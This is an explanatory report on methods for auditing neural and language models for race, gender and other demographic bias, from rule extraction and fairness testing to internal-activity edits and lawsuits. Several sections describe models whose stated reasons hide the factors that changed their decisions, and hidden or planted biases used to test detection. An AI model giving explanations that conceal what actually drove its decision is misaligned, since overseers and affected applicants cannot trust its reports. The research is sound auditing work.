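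The best argument for the method is that checking every sentence quickly becomes impractical as attributes are added. With ten attributes of five values each, a template produces about 9.8 million sentences, and checking them all at 1.6 seconds each would take about six months. Under the same settings as before, the formula gives a sample of only 431 sentences. The sample grows slowly because its size depends on the logarithm of the number of possible trees, not on the number of sentences.

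But small subgroups need much larger samples. In that template, a combination of three values, such as women over 50 in one region, covers only 0.8% of the sentences. A tree with a 20% error allowance could be wrong about every sentence in the group. Lowering the allowance to 0.8% would take about 7,000 sentences, and the tree would have to match the model on all of them. That is still far fewer than 9.8 million, so sampling would be worthwhile if such a simple tree could describe the model that accurately.

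Readable rules can also show skews that cancel out in a single score for each occupation. For example, a model may be more likely to predict "he" for older singers and "she" for younger ones.

### Linking rules to groups

A rule that does not mention a protected attribute can still affect groups differently through a proxy. Sabbatini, in *A Fairness-Oriented Visual Extension for the PSyKE Platform*, describes a tool that checks for this. The auditor extracts rules from a model, names the groups of interest and supplies a dataset of people. For each rule and group, the tool calculates

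coverage = members of the group whom the rule covers ÷ all members of the group × 100

It shows the results as a heatmap, a coloured grid with a row for each rule and a column for each group. If the groups have similar values in every row, the rules affect them evenly.

In one test, a model approved or refused loans, and the main extracted rule approved applicants with a good credit history. It covered 85.8% of men and 83.7% of women, so credit history was not acting as a strong proxy for gender. A second test used a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year:

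| Extracted rule, applied in order | Men covered | Women covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education below a set level: $50,000 or less | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Otherwise, if male: more than $50,000 | 25.3% | 0% |
| Otherwise: $50,000 or less | 0% | 22.5% |

These rules predict that no woman earns more than $50,000, which exaggerates the model's skew. The selection ratio for women was 0.36 in the data, 0.07 in the model's predictions and zero in the predictions of the extracted rules. The rules agreed with the model 91% of the time, but they missed the few women for whom the model had predicted a high income. A surrogate could just as easily hide a skew, so an auditor should use the rules to find a possible problem and then measure it on the model itself.

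One model was a random forest, and the other made predictions from the most similar people in the data. Neither was a deep network, but the tool needs only extracted rules, so it could also work with one if the rules describe the network well.

### Newer language models

BERT and RoBERTa are old, and they only fill in missing words. Chat models write free text, which an auditor has to convert into attributes before extracting rules, as in rule mining. Sovrano (2025) tried this on five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Bias in LLMs?*. The biases were planted, so the test shows whether rule extraction can find a known skew, though they did not involve protected attributes.

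Each model explained thousands of topics related to health, climate and gender equality. It also rated each topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common or how positive it was. Hidden instructions changed the explanations for some topics, for example by limiting them to one sentence when the topic was less common. Sovrano then measured features of the explanations, such as length and tone, and tested whether several methods could recover the hidden rules from the ratings and measurements.

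Ordinary surrogate trees recovered none of the planted rules exactly on any of the five models. The best method, RuleSHAP, first estimates how much each property matters and then favours rules that use the important ones. It ranked the correct rule first for 78% of the planted rules on GPT-4o but only 35% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The scoring counted near misses as failures, which partly explains the low scores. The ranking is important because RuleSHAP produced more than 2,300 rules for GPT-4o, far too many for an auditor to read.

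Angluin's approach could suit chat models that make yes-or-no decisions, since "would you shortlist this applicant?" is already a membership query. *Probing Language Models*, a University of Oslo proposal for a master's thesis, suggests using it on GPT models with groups drawn from census data. One obstacle is that chat models' answers are noisy, and a single stray answer could delete a correct rule or add a false one. Repeating each query and taking the majority answer would reduce this risk but require several times as many queries.

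## Automated search for inputs that reveal unequal treatment

Automated search extends counterfactual probing beyond handwritten cases. Software generates inputs, changes an attribute in each, and looks for those where the model's decision changes.

### Generating test cases for tabular models

Themis, an early tool, picks a random value for every attribute, makes a copy with a different sex or race, and runs the model on both. The share of pairs with different outputs shows how common unequal treatment is among random inputs, though not among real applicants. Random generation is slow when unequal treatment is rare. If it affects one input in 1,000, an auditor needs about 3,000 pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Aequitas, from 2018, also starts with random inputs, but then searches for more cases near any it finds.

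A combinatorial test set covers the possibilities more evenly. Patel, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, in *A Combinatorial Approach to Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models*, took this idea from ordinary software testing, where most failures depend on only a few factors at once. In their example, a model decides on college admissions from gender (three values), race (four), state (ten) and final score (eight ranges). There are 960 combinations, but 80 cases are enough to include every valid pair of values. The model admitted a white man from California with a score of 92 but rejected a Black woman with the same state and score. Because the two applicants differ in both race and gender, a further test would be needed to show which one mattered.

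They tested twelve models, including three small neural networks, and in some of them more than 40% of the test cases revealed unequal treatment.

Gradient-guided search, used by the 2020 tool ADF, uses the network's weights to choose which case to test next. A gradient shows how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Suppose a lender approves scores above 0.5, and a network gives a man 0.62 and an otherwise identical woman 0.58, so both get the loan. If the gradient shows that lower savings would reduce both scores, the search lowers both applicants' savings until the scores are 0.52 and 0.48, and only the man is approved. This takes far fewer attempts than random generation, but it requires access to the weights and can stall where small changes barely affect the output.

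### Discrimination clusters

A changed decision shows that a protected attribute mattered, but not how much. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) instead count how many different outcomes one person could get. Their tool, HyFair, runs the network with every combination of protected attributes while keeping the person's other attributes fixed. It then sorts the scores into bands 0.05 wide, which allows at most 20 distinct outcomes. If the scores for four combinations are 0.12, 0.31, 0.34 and 0.58, the middle two share a band, so the person has three distinct outcomes.

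HyFair uses simulated annealing to search for the person with the most outcomes. It starts from a case of unequal treatment and usually moves to cases with more outcomes, but sometimes accepts one with fewer to avoid getting stuck.

Akash and colleagues tested 20 small networks that predict a person's income or whether a bank customer will sign up for a service. In the 12 income networks, the worst case averaged 16 to 20 outcomes across runs. In six of the bank networks, it had six to nine. An undirected random walk came within one outcome of simulated annealing on every network, so guiding the search added little here.

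Counting outcomes helps an auditor decide which cases to examine first. For one income network, the search found an average of 2,245 cases of unequal treatment, but fewer than four reached the maximum of 19 outcomes. The count does not show which group the network disfavours. It also depends on where the bands fall, since scores of 0.149 and 0.151 count as different outcomes.

HyFair then trains a decision tree to describe where the worst cases occur. For the same income network, one such region covered unmarried people who worked roughly 40 to 64 hours a week, with further conditions on their employer, country of birth and capital gains. A developer can stop the network from deciding such cases, though someone else then has to decide them. Doing this cut the share of searched inputs with unequal treatment from 88% to 38%.

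Retraining on the cases the search found was less reliable. In this network, it cut the share to 49% but raised the maximum from 19 outcomes to 20. The maximum rose in six of the 18 networks that Akash and colleagues retrained, and several others were already at 20. An auditor who checked only the number of cases could therefore miss an increase in the maximum.

### Proving that no case exists

However many cases a search tries, it cannot show that a model has no unequal treatment. Formal verification can, because it reasons about every possible input at once. HyFair gives a mathematical solver two copies of the network, with the same ordinary attributes x but different protected attributes z₁ and z₂, and asks for the largest possible difference between their scores:

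maximum of |F(x, z₁) − F(x, z₂)| over all x, z₁ and z₂

The solver may prove that changing a protected attribute can't change any person's score by more than 0.05. Otherwise, it can produce a counterexample, from which HyFair starts its search.

This is difficult because each neuron in these networks is either on or off, and the solver has to account for every pattern. Ten neurons have 1,024 possible patterns. The largest network that Akash and colleagues tested has 318 neurons and so about 10^96 possible patterns. Solvers can rule out many patterns together, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Proving that nobody has more than k outcomes is even harder, because it takes k + 1 copies of the network.

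Language models are far larger than this, and an auditor would first have to define mathematically which passages of text differ only in what they reveal about race.

Even for small networks, a solver's failure to find unequal treatment does not necessarily prove that there is none. Akash and colleagues treat two of the bank networks as certified fair, but their comparison shows that Fairify, an earlier verification tool, found unequal treatment in both. They acknowledge that their certification depends on a time limit and on the starting cases.

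### Factors missing from a language model's reasoning

An auditor might hope to spot unequal treatment by reading a language model's reasoning. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a black-box pipeline that searches for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. It works as follows:

1. Software sorts the inputs, such as job applications, into ten clusters of similar texts and picks three from each.
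2. A language model reads these 30 inputs, but not the tested model's answers, and proposes factors that might influence a decision. For each factor, it also writes instructions for strengthening and weakening it.
3. A second language model follows the instructions to make two versions of each application. A third checks a sample of pairs for unintended changes, and the pipeline drops factors whose pairs fail too often.
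4. The tested model decides on the original applications. The pipeline drops any factor that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers.
5. The tested model then decides on the paired versions, starting with about 200 pairs per factor and doubling the number at each stage. The pipeline applies McNemar's test to the results. It also drops a factor if the model cites it in more than 30% of the answers in discordant pairs.

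Testing in stages saves money because the pipeline can stop testing a factor early when the evidence is very strong or the factor has almost no chance of reaching significance. To keep the repeated checks from adding false alarms, the early thresholds are much stricter. With 90 factors, a factor's p-value must be below about one in a million halfway through the data, and below one in 1,800 at the end. Early stopping cut the cost by about a third, to roughly $5,000 for the whole study.

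Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models released in 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. The table shows the factors that changed decisions but that the models rarely cited. Effect sizes are percentage-point differences in acceptance rates.

| Task | Favouring women | Favouring racial or ethnic minorities | Other factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
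| Hiring | 5 models, 2.8 to 5.1 | 5 models, 2.7 to 5.1 | Spanish ability: 1 model, 4.0 |
| Loans | 5 models, 1.5 to 2.8 | 2 models, 2.0 to 6.0 | Good English: 3 models, 2.1 to 4.8; formal tone: 2 models, 3.3 to 4.4; minority religion: 1 model, 3.7 |
| University admissions | 3 models, 2.6 to 6.0 | 4 models, 2.6 to 5.8 | None |

In hiring, all the racial effects favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people. No effect in any task favoured men or a racial majority. The hiring results match most hand-designed hiring audits of recent models. However, the hiring test covered only one software job, and any preference for women may differ in other occupations.

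A model's stated reasons for a decision can mislead, as shown by a pair of loan applications from a janitor with an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the application that described him as Caucasian, calling the income suspiciously high for a janitor and raising possible fraud. It approved the one that described him as African American, calling the same income strong.

The effect of Spanish ability was unexpected because the job did not require it. To see whether the models valued languages in general, Arcuschin and colleagues compared four languages on 200 pairs each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points in all four models, while French and German had little effect and Mandarin had a large effect in only one model. The pattern suggests that the models respond to the ethnic background that Spanish implies, but none of the results remained statistically significant after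 correction for multiple tests. The follow-up also left out QwQ-32B, the model in which the pipeline had found the effect.

### How solid the effects are

Some of the 52 effects the pipeline reported reflect the same skew. Hiring alone had six versions of the gender factor, some of which changed pronouns and others first names.

Of the 52 effects, 35 (67%) have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. The other 17 intervals include zero, so they are consistent with no effect. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2.9-point preference for women in hiring has an interval from −0.4 to 6.1.

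All 52 effects passed McNemar's test after correction for the number of factors, including the 17 that could be noise judging by their confidence intervals alone. Those 17 are better supported than their intervals suggest, because the intervals come from the Agresti–Caffo formula, which usually makes them too wide for this kind of data. The formula is meant for two separate groups of applicants and ignores the fact that the two versions of each application are otherwise alike. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's 6.0-point preference for minority loan applicants has a reported margin of error of 3.3 points, but its p-value implies a margin of about 1.6.

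The sizes of these skews are less certain. When Arcuschin and colleagues regenerated the hiring pairs three times for the smaller Gemma model, the advantage for women was 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points. An effect that passes a strict test is, if anything, more likely to be an overestimate, since luck may have helped it pass. The researchers describe the sizes as lower bounds because strict tests suppress borderline results, but missing some skews does not make the reported ones too small.

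The pipeline can also miss a skew in one run that it finds in another. In five runs of the loan task on that model, it found a gender effect every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice.

In another check, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in the larger Gemma model through its instructions. The pipeline detected 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to hide, and correctly dropped all 40 that the model was told to state. But these instructions told the model always to approve or reject certain applicants, so the result is weak evidence that the pipeline can detect a gap as small as three points.

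The results may miss some unequal treatment because the pipeline discards any factor that the model openly cites. In a separate test, good English raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 21.5 points, far more than any effect in the table. The pipeline excluded English ability because the model cited it in 79% of its answers, even though it can be a proxy for national origin.

Grok 4.1 Fast had no hidden effects in admissions partly because it mentioned race so often. It discussed one race-related factor in 67.5% of its answers to the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant, and the pipeline could count such a mention as citing the applicant's background.

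### Searching for prompts that skew images

A similar search can test whether an image generator is as balanced as it appears on standard prompts. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, introduced a method called Bias-Guided Prompt Search. A language model writes a prompt one word or word fragment at a time, with instructions not to mention gender. At each step, the software gives the unfinished prompts to the image generator, and a small classifier reads the generator's internal activity to estimate how likely the picture is to show a man, for example. The software keeps the ten prompts with the highest scores and extends them:

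score = log(probability of the prompt) + λ × log(average probability of the target group)

The first term favours natural sentences, and λ sets how much the skew matters. Suppose the log of the first probability is −20 for one prompt and −22 for another, and their chances of showing a man are 60% and 80%. With λ = 1, the more natural first prompt scores higher, at −20.5 against −22.2. Raising λ to 10 puts the second prompt ahead, at −24.2 against −25.1.

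Small additions to a prompt can sharply change the gender balance of the generated images. In the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%.

Plitsis and colleagues also tested two versions of this generator that other researchers had adjusted to reduce such skews, one by further training and one with a method called DiffLens. Before counting, they removed prompts that revealed a gender.

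| Prompts | Men, retrained version | Men, DiffLens version | Women, retrained version | Women, DiffLens version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard occupation prompts | 49% | 31% | 51% | 69% |
| Language model alone | 59% | 44% | 36% | 56% |
| Language model told to skew subtly | 73% | 46% | 41% | 65% |
| Guided search (λ = 100) | 76% | 67% | 42% | 71% |

The retrained version was almost perfectly balanced on standard prompts but drew 76% men on prompts from the guided search, so its correction did not carry over fully to other prompts. The search was hardly necessary to show this, because telling a language model to skew the prompts produced 73% men, and each figure has a margin of about five points. The search was clearly better than this at finding prompts that made the DiffLens version draw men, but it failed to find prompts that made the retrained version draw mostly women.

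Results on newer generators were also mixed. On SDXL, the search reached 83% women and the instructed language model reached 50%. On Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the instructed language model produced stronger skews in both directions, possibly because Plitsis and colleagues used a version of the search that needed less computation there. The simple instruction is therefore a better first step for an auditor, especially since the search requires access to the generator's internal activity.

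Prompts found by the search can also help to correct a skew. Plitsis and colleagues gave the retrained model extra training on these prompts, after which men made up 47% of the people it drew for male-seeking prompts. The figure was 71% after the same amount of extra training on standard prompts.

### Objections to generated cases

Generated cases may describe people who could not exist. If software changes only the recorded sex of a married man, it may produce a woman whose family role is "husband". Akash and colleagues use simple rules to exclude some of these cases, but admit that others remain. Patel and colleagues mine association rules from the training data and keep only cases that obey them. In their admissions example, every applicant from California must have a score of at least 70. This removes many impossible cases, but it may also remove cases that describe unusual people who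 do exist, because such rules can have exceptions.

A strange case can still prove that a network responds to a protected attribute, but it is weaker evidence that any real applicant would be harmed. The janitor with an income of $156,564 came from a synthetic dataset. Flagging his income as suspicious was reasonable in itself, but the model treated him unequally because it did so for only one version of him.

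When software rewrites text, it may change more than the auditor intended. Arcuschin and colleagues' quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors for this reason, and 65% in hiring. Rewrites meant to vary the prestige of a candidate's school also replaced a bachelor's degree with a two-year degree. Rewrites meant to vary age also changed the candidate's experience, and none of those pairs passed the check. Removing the age factor was right, but as a result, the lack of an age effect in the hiring results is not evidence that the models treat older candidates equally.

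The check is also imperfect. On 75 pairs, its ratings were within one point of a human's on a five-point scale 80% of the time, but a one-point difference can decide whether a pair passes. The formal-tone factor passed, yet in one published example the casual applicant wants a loan to "relax and have some great times", while the formal one wants his family to recharge and create lasting memories. A lender might respond to the mention of family as well as to the tone. Image prompts have the same weakness. One prompt that produced female engineers mentioned a red dress, which strongly suggests a woman.

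Worst cases are also a poor guide to how often unequal treatment occurs. Two of Akash and colleagues' income networks had almost the same maximum, about 17 outcomes for one person. Yet 57% of the inputs the search tried on one network revealed some unequal treatment, compared with only 0.4% on the other. Even these percentages describe inputs the search chose, not the people a bank would see. Similarly, the 76% figure for the retrained image generator comes from prompts selected to produce men, and ordinary users may rarely write anything like them.

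Arcuschin and colleagues' method largely avoids this last problem because it calculates each effect over all the applications tested, not just those where the decision changed. But their loan and admissions applications were synthetic, so an auditor who wants to know how many people a skew affects would have to measure it again on real applications.

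## Evidence from inside the network

Most of the audits described so far need only a model's inputs and outputs. An auditor who has the weights can also study the network's internal activity, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes an input. The strongest evidence of this kind comes from altering the activity and observing how a decision changes, while the weakest shows only that the network associates a group with something else.

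### Associations between word vectors

In earlier language systems, each word had one fixed embedding, or word vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar ways have similar vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that much of the information about gender lay along a single direction. They subtracted "he" from "she", "man" from "woman" and so on, and took the direction that these differences had most in common. A word's position along it is

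gender score = w · g

Here w is the word's vector, g is the gender direction scaled to length one, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If g is (0.6, 0.8), a "nurse" vector of (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.70, which leans female, and an "engineer" vector of (0.5, −0.5) scores −0.10, which leans slightly male.

The Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017, compares whole sets of words. It adapts the same psychological test as Bai and colleagues' later word-pairing task. For two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, it calculates

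s(w) = average similarity of w to the words in A − average similarity of w to the words in B

effect size = (average s in X − average s in Y) ÷ standard deviation of s across X and Y

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose A contains male words and B female words, and s is 0.20 for "engineer" and 0.10 for "scientist" (the words in X), and −0.10 for "librarian" and −0.20 for "nurse" (the words in Y). The averages for X and Y are 0.15 and −0.15, and the standard deviation across all four words is 0.158, so the effect size is 0.30 ÷ 0.158 = 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, the auditor reshuffles the target words between X and Y and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the original. Four words can be split into two pairs in only six ways, so the p-value cannot fall below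 about 0.17, and a real test needs longer lists.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a correction that subtracts the gender component from words such as job titles, so that the gender score of "nurse" is exactly zero. But in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg showed that such corrections mostly hide the association. Words that had leaned female still sat close to one another, and a classifier could still separate them from words that had leaned male. Stereotypes affect many of the numbers in a vector, so removing one direction leaves many traces of them. An auditor should therefore not judge a correction only by the measure it was designed to reduce.

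### Probes

In newer models, a word's vector depends on the surrounding text and changes from layer to layer. An auditor can test whether the vectors at one layer carry information about gender by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts gender from them. If the probe does well on new examples, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form.

As with race in X-rays, the model may still make no use of it. Suppose the last layer of a hiring network holds two numbers, experience and gender, and the network calculates

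score = 2 × experience + 0 × gender

A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations, could detect gender perfectly even if gender had no effect on the network's score. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, add that it is hard to separate what the probe has learned from what the network had learned. A probe can also miss information that the network stores in a complicated way, so a failed probe does not show that the information is absent.

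A model can carry readable information about race while its decisions barely differ between groups. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Google's Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. The average difference in activity between the two groups grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-last, though this was still only about 1% of the size of the activity itself. The model approved 27.3% of the white-named applicants and 27.1% of the Black-named ones. It made different decisions within only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

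### Concept activation vectors

Unlike a probe, a concept activation vector links the attribute to the model's output. As Du and colleagues describe it, the auditor collects examples of a concept, such as photographs of women, and a random set of other images. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets using the model's internal activity, and the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. The auditor then calculates how the output would change if the activity moved slightly in that direction, or adds the vector to the activity and observes how the output changes.

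In one example, an image classifier estimated whether a photograph showed a doctor. Moving its internal activity in the "not woman" direction sharply raised its confidence that the person was a doctor, so the classifier had linked doctors with men.

The result depends on the example images. If the photographs of women were mostly taken indoors, the vector would partly represent indoor scenes. The auditor can repeat the test with different images to see whether the result holds.

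### Tracing a stereotype through the network

Causal mediation analysis looks for the parts of a network that carry an effect. Vig and colleagues applied it to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect of the change is

total effect = 13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

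To measure how much of this effect passes through one neuron, the auditor records the neuron's value for the "man" sentence, then runs the "nurse" sentence with the neuron held at that value. If the ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.21, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.21 ÷ 0.14 − 1 = 0.5. Running the "man" sentence with the neuron held at its value for the "nurse" sentence gives the direct effect, which bypasses the neuron.

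The effects were concentrated in a few of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, which pass information between words. On sentences from the WinoBias pronoun test, changing ten heads had as much effect as changing all 144. A copy of the model with random weights showed almost no effect, so the associations came from training.

However, some of the neurons that the "nurse" test identifies may handle ordinary grammar and have little to do with stereotypes about nurses, because a model should predict "he" after "man".

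### Adding a signal to the activity

An auditor can also shift the network's internal activity in a chosen direction and see whether the decision changes. Tripathy and Buckmann took the average difference in activity between Black-named and white-named applications, multiplied it by up to 40, and added it to the activity for 32 white-named applicants whom Gemma-3 had approved. In the middle layers, the largest shift turned almost all the approvals into rejections. Shifting the activity the other way for rejected Black-named applicants rarely produced an approval.

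So the model's decisions can respond to this signal even though its ordinary decisions were equal, but a push 40 times the natural difference is far outside normal use. Pushes based on differences between names of the same race had much less effect, which suggests that race matters. But those differences were smaller, so the pushes may have been weaker. The pattern varied by model. In Qwen2.5, the push mostly changed approvals of Black-named applicants, and in Llama-3.1 it produced no reliable changes.

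Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction for expertise by comparing statements from experts and novices. Adding it raised the share of candidates that Gemma-2 2B would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 24.8%. They report that candidates' positions along this direction varied by race and gender, but hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups in any of the three small models they tested.

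### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

The most practical use of this access is to edit the model's internal activity while it makes real decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés from IT workers and asked eight models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias.

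With little other context, the average racial gaps were two percentage points or less, although GPT-4o favoured women by nearly four. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the employer's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

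The models' explanations did not reveal the skew. Claude Sonnet 4 gave different decisions for the same résumé in 63 cases, and its reasoning never acknowledged race or gender.

Other studies also found that instructions to ignore group membership are unreliable. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models favoured women in a Japanese hiring test even when told to ignore the name and gender. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that instructions to ignore race and gender reduced the gaps between groups but moved the answers further from those the models gave when they did not have that information.

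Karvonen and Marks therefore edited the activity of the four open-weight models. They found a race direction and a gender direction by comparing average activity between groups on a separate set of invented decisions. At every layer and every word, they then moved the activity to the midpoint between the groups:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v is the original activity, u is the unit-length race or gender direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If men average 4 along the gender direction and women average 10, b is 7. Every candidate's value is then set to 7, including one that started at 9.5. Simple erasure, which sets the value to zero instead, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

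The table shows the average gaps across the four instructions when the employer was Meta, calculated from the published results. The favoured group is in brackets. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Model | Race gap before | Race gap after | Gender gap before | Gender gap after | MMLU (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 (Black) | 0.6 (white) | 6.8 (women) | 2.4 (women) | −0.1 |
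| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 (Black) | 0.2 (Black) | 2.6 (women) | 0.7 (women) | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 (Black) | 0.5 (Black) | 2.0 (women) | 1.1 (women) | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 (Black) | 0.5 (white) | 0.3 (women) | 0.5 (men) | −0.5 |

The reduction in the racial gaps is impressive, especially since the directions came from different material. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, which would remain visible if names were removed. In that test, the edit overcorrected slightly in Gemma-3 12B, changing an average gap of 7.6 points in favour of historically Black colleges to one of 2.1 points against them.

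The averages overstate how much the edit reduced gender gaps, because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another. Ignoring direction, its average gender gap fell only from 2.6 points to 2.3. The 5.4-point gap was up from 3.6 before the edit, though with only 111 résumés the increase could be chance.

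The edit also raised the share of candidates Gemma-3 12B accepted for an interview, from about 48% to 67% for white candidates and from about 59% to 67% for Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to correcting bias, but the gap could have been closed without raising both rates above 59%. In the simpler prompts, where there was little skew to correct, acceptance rates changed by less than two percentage points.

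### Where internal edits fail

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of this edit as of December 2026. Related experiments suggest that a direction found in one setting may not work in another. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had Gemma 2B make university admissions decisions, and it admitted 62% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. They searched for the part of the model's internal activity that, when copied from one applicant to another, changed the decision as changing the name would. Replacing that part with its average across races cut their bias score by 57% in admissions and by 38% in a similar hiring task.

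When the same applicants' details were presented as a bulleted list, the edit cut acceptance from about 41% to 4%. The bias score still improved, because a model that rejects nearly everyone treats all groups much the same. An auditor therefore needs to check acceptance rates as well as the gap between groups.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, found a similar problem with BBQ, a widely used test of stereotypes. Some of its questions lack the information needed for an answer, so the right response is "unknown". For these questions,

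bias score = share answered × (2 × share of answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

If a model answers 90% of the unanswerable questions and 70% of its answers fit the stereotype, the score is 0.36. If it answers only 45%, the score halves to 0.18, even though its answers are just as stereotyped. Answering fewer of these questions is an improvement, but the model can also stop answering questions that do have an answer. In one test, an internal edit wrongly changed the answers to 20.8% of 1,500 such questions to "unknown". The effect depended on the model. In Llama-3.2 3B, the answer rate barely changed and the stereotyped preferences themselves declined.

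An edit also covers only the attributes the auditor has chosen. Karvonen and Marks used one direction for race (Black and white) and one for gender (men and women), so they did not test whether the edit would help with age, disability or other racial groups. Some signals may be hard to isolate. Tripathy and Buckmann applied sparse autoencoders, which break the network's activity into many separate features, and found no feature that clearly represented race.

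Outside auditors cannot try any of these interventions on closed models. Karvonen and Marks found large gaps in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but could not edit those models, so the developers would have to test the interventions themselves or give an auditor access.

### Comparing a model before and after tuning

Some developers release a model's weights from before and after tuning, which allows a better test of whether tuning causes the preference for women and minority candidates. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), a study of 29 models and 177 occupations, compared ten such pairs. Overall, tuned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. After tuning, the effects were about five times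 as large for women and Black candidates, and two and a half times as large for disabled candidates.

Internal activity in Olmo-3 32B showed a similar pattern when researchers measured how much each attribute pushed the decision towards hiring at every layer. By the final layer, tuning had shifted this push upwards for women and Black candidates and slightly downwards for disabled candidates. Disability appeared less often than race or gender in the safety part of the model's tuning data, which may explain the difference, but the study did not test this by changing the data.

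This is much stronger evidence that tuning matters than a comparison of different models would be, but it does not show that tuning created the preferences from nothing. Before tuning, the models barely responded to qualifications either, and tuning made the weight on qualifications roughly three to five times as large. Some of the growth in the effects of race and gender may therefore come from the models learning to make hiring decisions at all.

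## Observations of deployed systems

Records of systems in use can show what laboratory audits leave out, such as how the software affects real applicants and suspects, and how often recruiters or police officers overrule it. They can also show feedback, when developers train the next version on decisions that the last one influenced. But these records make it hard to separate the software's effect from the effects of who applied and what the employer did. Much of what the public knows comes from lawsuits and press reports, not measurements.

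### Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known case is a tool for ranking job applicants that Amazon abandoned before 2018, when Reuters reported on it. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". According to Reuters, Amazon had trained it on ten years of past résumés, most of them from men. Engineers made it ignore particular words but could not be sure that it would not use other proxies for gender.

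Reuters relied on unnamed insiders for its report on Amazon's recruiting tool. No outsider tested the tool, its selection rates never became public, and it is not known to have contained a deep network. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The case illustrates how a model can learn from biased records, but it provides no measurement of the skew.

### The Workday case

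Workday sells recruitment software to large employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and got none of them. He and other plaintiffs now allege that Workday's tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people. Workday denies the allegation, and no court has yet decided whether it is true.

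The Workday case concerns three features, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday told the court that Candidate Skills Match uses artificial intelligence to extract skills and that it reports results such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". It is unclear from this description whether the feature contains a deep network.

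The rulings so far decide which claims may go ahead. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age claim (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025). The court applied a standard "loosely akin to a plausibility standard", which does not require proof of a skew. In 2026, the judge held that federal age-discrimination law covers job applicants, HR Dive reported. That July, she refused Workday an immediate appeal on that point, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

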